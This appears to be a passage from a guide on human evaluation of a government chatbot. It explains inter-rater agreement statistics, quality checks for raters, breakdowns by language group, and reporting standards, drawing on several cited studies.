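Kraus and Kroll recommend chance-corrected statistics because simple percentages can hide disagreement. Their two classifiers agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09. One flagged 87 questions as controversial and the other flagged 1,052, but they flagged only 64 of the same questions. The safest choice is to publish the full table of counts along with kappa, so readers can see where the raters disagreed. Cohen's kappa works for two raters. For larger groups, Kraus and Kroll recommend Fleiss' kappa if everyone judges every item and Krippendorff's alpha otherwise.

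None of these statistics can detect a shared mistake. If both officers learned the rules from last year's handbook, they could approve the same out-of-date deadline every time and still have a kappa of 1. Raters can also share a bias without agreeing perfectly. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, crowdworkers gave more positive ratings than experts did, and their agreement with the experts was usually low (a median of 0.33 after correcting for chance).

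Low agreement about values may reflect real differences of opinion rather than poor evaluation. If half of the applicants always want the chatbot to encourage doubtful claims and half never want it to, kappa will be about zero, even if everyone answers carefully. In Kraus and Kroll's survey, agreement was 0.21 by Krippendorff's alpha. The researchers treat the variation as useful information about users' views, but nobody answered the same question twice, so some of it could be noise.

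### Use checks that catch different faults

| Check | Chatbot example | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer items | Include some answers with the deadline removed | Carelessness or lack of knowledge | Mistakes in the answer key |
| Repeated items | Show the same answer again a week later | Unstable ratings | Errors the rater makes every time |
| Free-text reasons | Ask why the rater accepted the answer | Misunderstood questions | Motives the rater doesn't mention |
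| Breakdown by group | Compare Hindi and Telugu speakers | Problems that an overall average hides | Differences within a group |

Test questions with known answers can screen out many potential evaluators. In *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015), only 32 of 168 workers passed a qualifying quiz about relationships described in biomedical text. The group's most common answer then matched the experts' on all 20 items where three experts had agreed, but on only 23 of the 40 where one expert had dissented. A test made from items that experts disagree on could penalise raters for reasonable answers, while one made only from items they agree on might be too easy.

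The department also has to check the answer key. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) didn't automatically side with experts when they disagreed with crowdworkers. Instead, one of the researchers judged each disputed item again. This can correct an expert's mistake, but it leaves the decision to one person, so the department would do better to have two officers check disputed items against the published rules. Known-answer items don't suit the question about encouraging doubtful applications, because the key would only contain somebody's opinion.

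Repeated items should use the same format both times, because a different answer may come from a change in format rather than from carelessness. In *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022), some experts ordered phrases differently when they assigned levels directly than when they compared the phrases with each other.

Asking raters for their reasons would quickly have explained the original disagreement about the deadline. A rater who writes "The eligibility rules are correct" is checking accuracy but not completeness. The department could collect reasons for every rejection and a random sample of acceptances, since a missing deadline is most dangerous when no rater objects.

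Suppose 18 of 20 Hindi speakers can follow an answer in Hindi, but only one of five Telugu speakers can follow the Telugu version. The overall figure is 76%, so the problem is visible only when the results are broken down by language. With only five Telugu speakers tested, the true share who could follow the answer might be anywhere from about 4% to 62%. The department should have a Telugu-speaking officer read the answer straight away, and recruit more Telugu speakers before deciding how serious the problem is.

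A department should also decide in advance when a failed check will exclude an evaluator. Kraus and Kroll used one control question and excluded six of the 86 people they recruited. If a department chooses its exclusions after seeing the results, it can remove people whose opinions it dislikes. Reporting the results with and without the excluded evaluators shows readers how much the exclusions changed them.

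### Record who judged and how

Published research often omits the details that outsiders need to assess a panel of evaluators. Mei and colleagues reviewed 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, all of which used people to evaluate longer generated texts.

| Information | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of outputs judged | 85% |
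| Number of raters | 77% |
| Anything about raters' backgrounds | 71% |
| Instructions for raters | About half |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Where researchers recruited raters | 35% |
| How researchers resolved disagreements | About 30% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Removal of poor-quality ratings | 6% |

The researchers would expect most studies to report 15 or 16 of the 20 details on their checklist, but the median paper reported seven. Among papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three. None used a power analysis, a calculation of how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Of the papers that described their raters, 13% used their own authors.

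These figures measure disclosure, so some of the other 94% may have removed poor ratings without saying so. But Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however vague. An older survey, *LongEval* (2023), found that 12 of 44 papers on summarising long texts reported agreement. The newer figure of 46% may reflect better habits, but the two surveys covered different kinds of papers.

Even careful researchers can make mistakes when reporting agreement. Mei and colleagues offer a paragraph about their own project as a template for good reporting. It gives their agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, but their methods section gives 81%.

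The department's record could also fit in a paragraph covering who the officers and applicants were, how the department recruited, trained and paid them, and which questions each group answered. It would include the 100 shared answers, the table of agreement, and how many people were excluded and why. The Hindustan Times article also recommends recording whether raters saw an AI's suggestions first and when the department last updated its test questions from real use. It recommends keeping routine requests separate from difficult cases. If the chatbot handles 95% of routine questions well but only 60% of difficult ones, a test with equal numbers of each will give 77.5%, which doesn't show how well it handles either kind.
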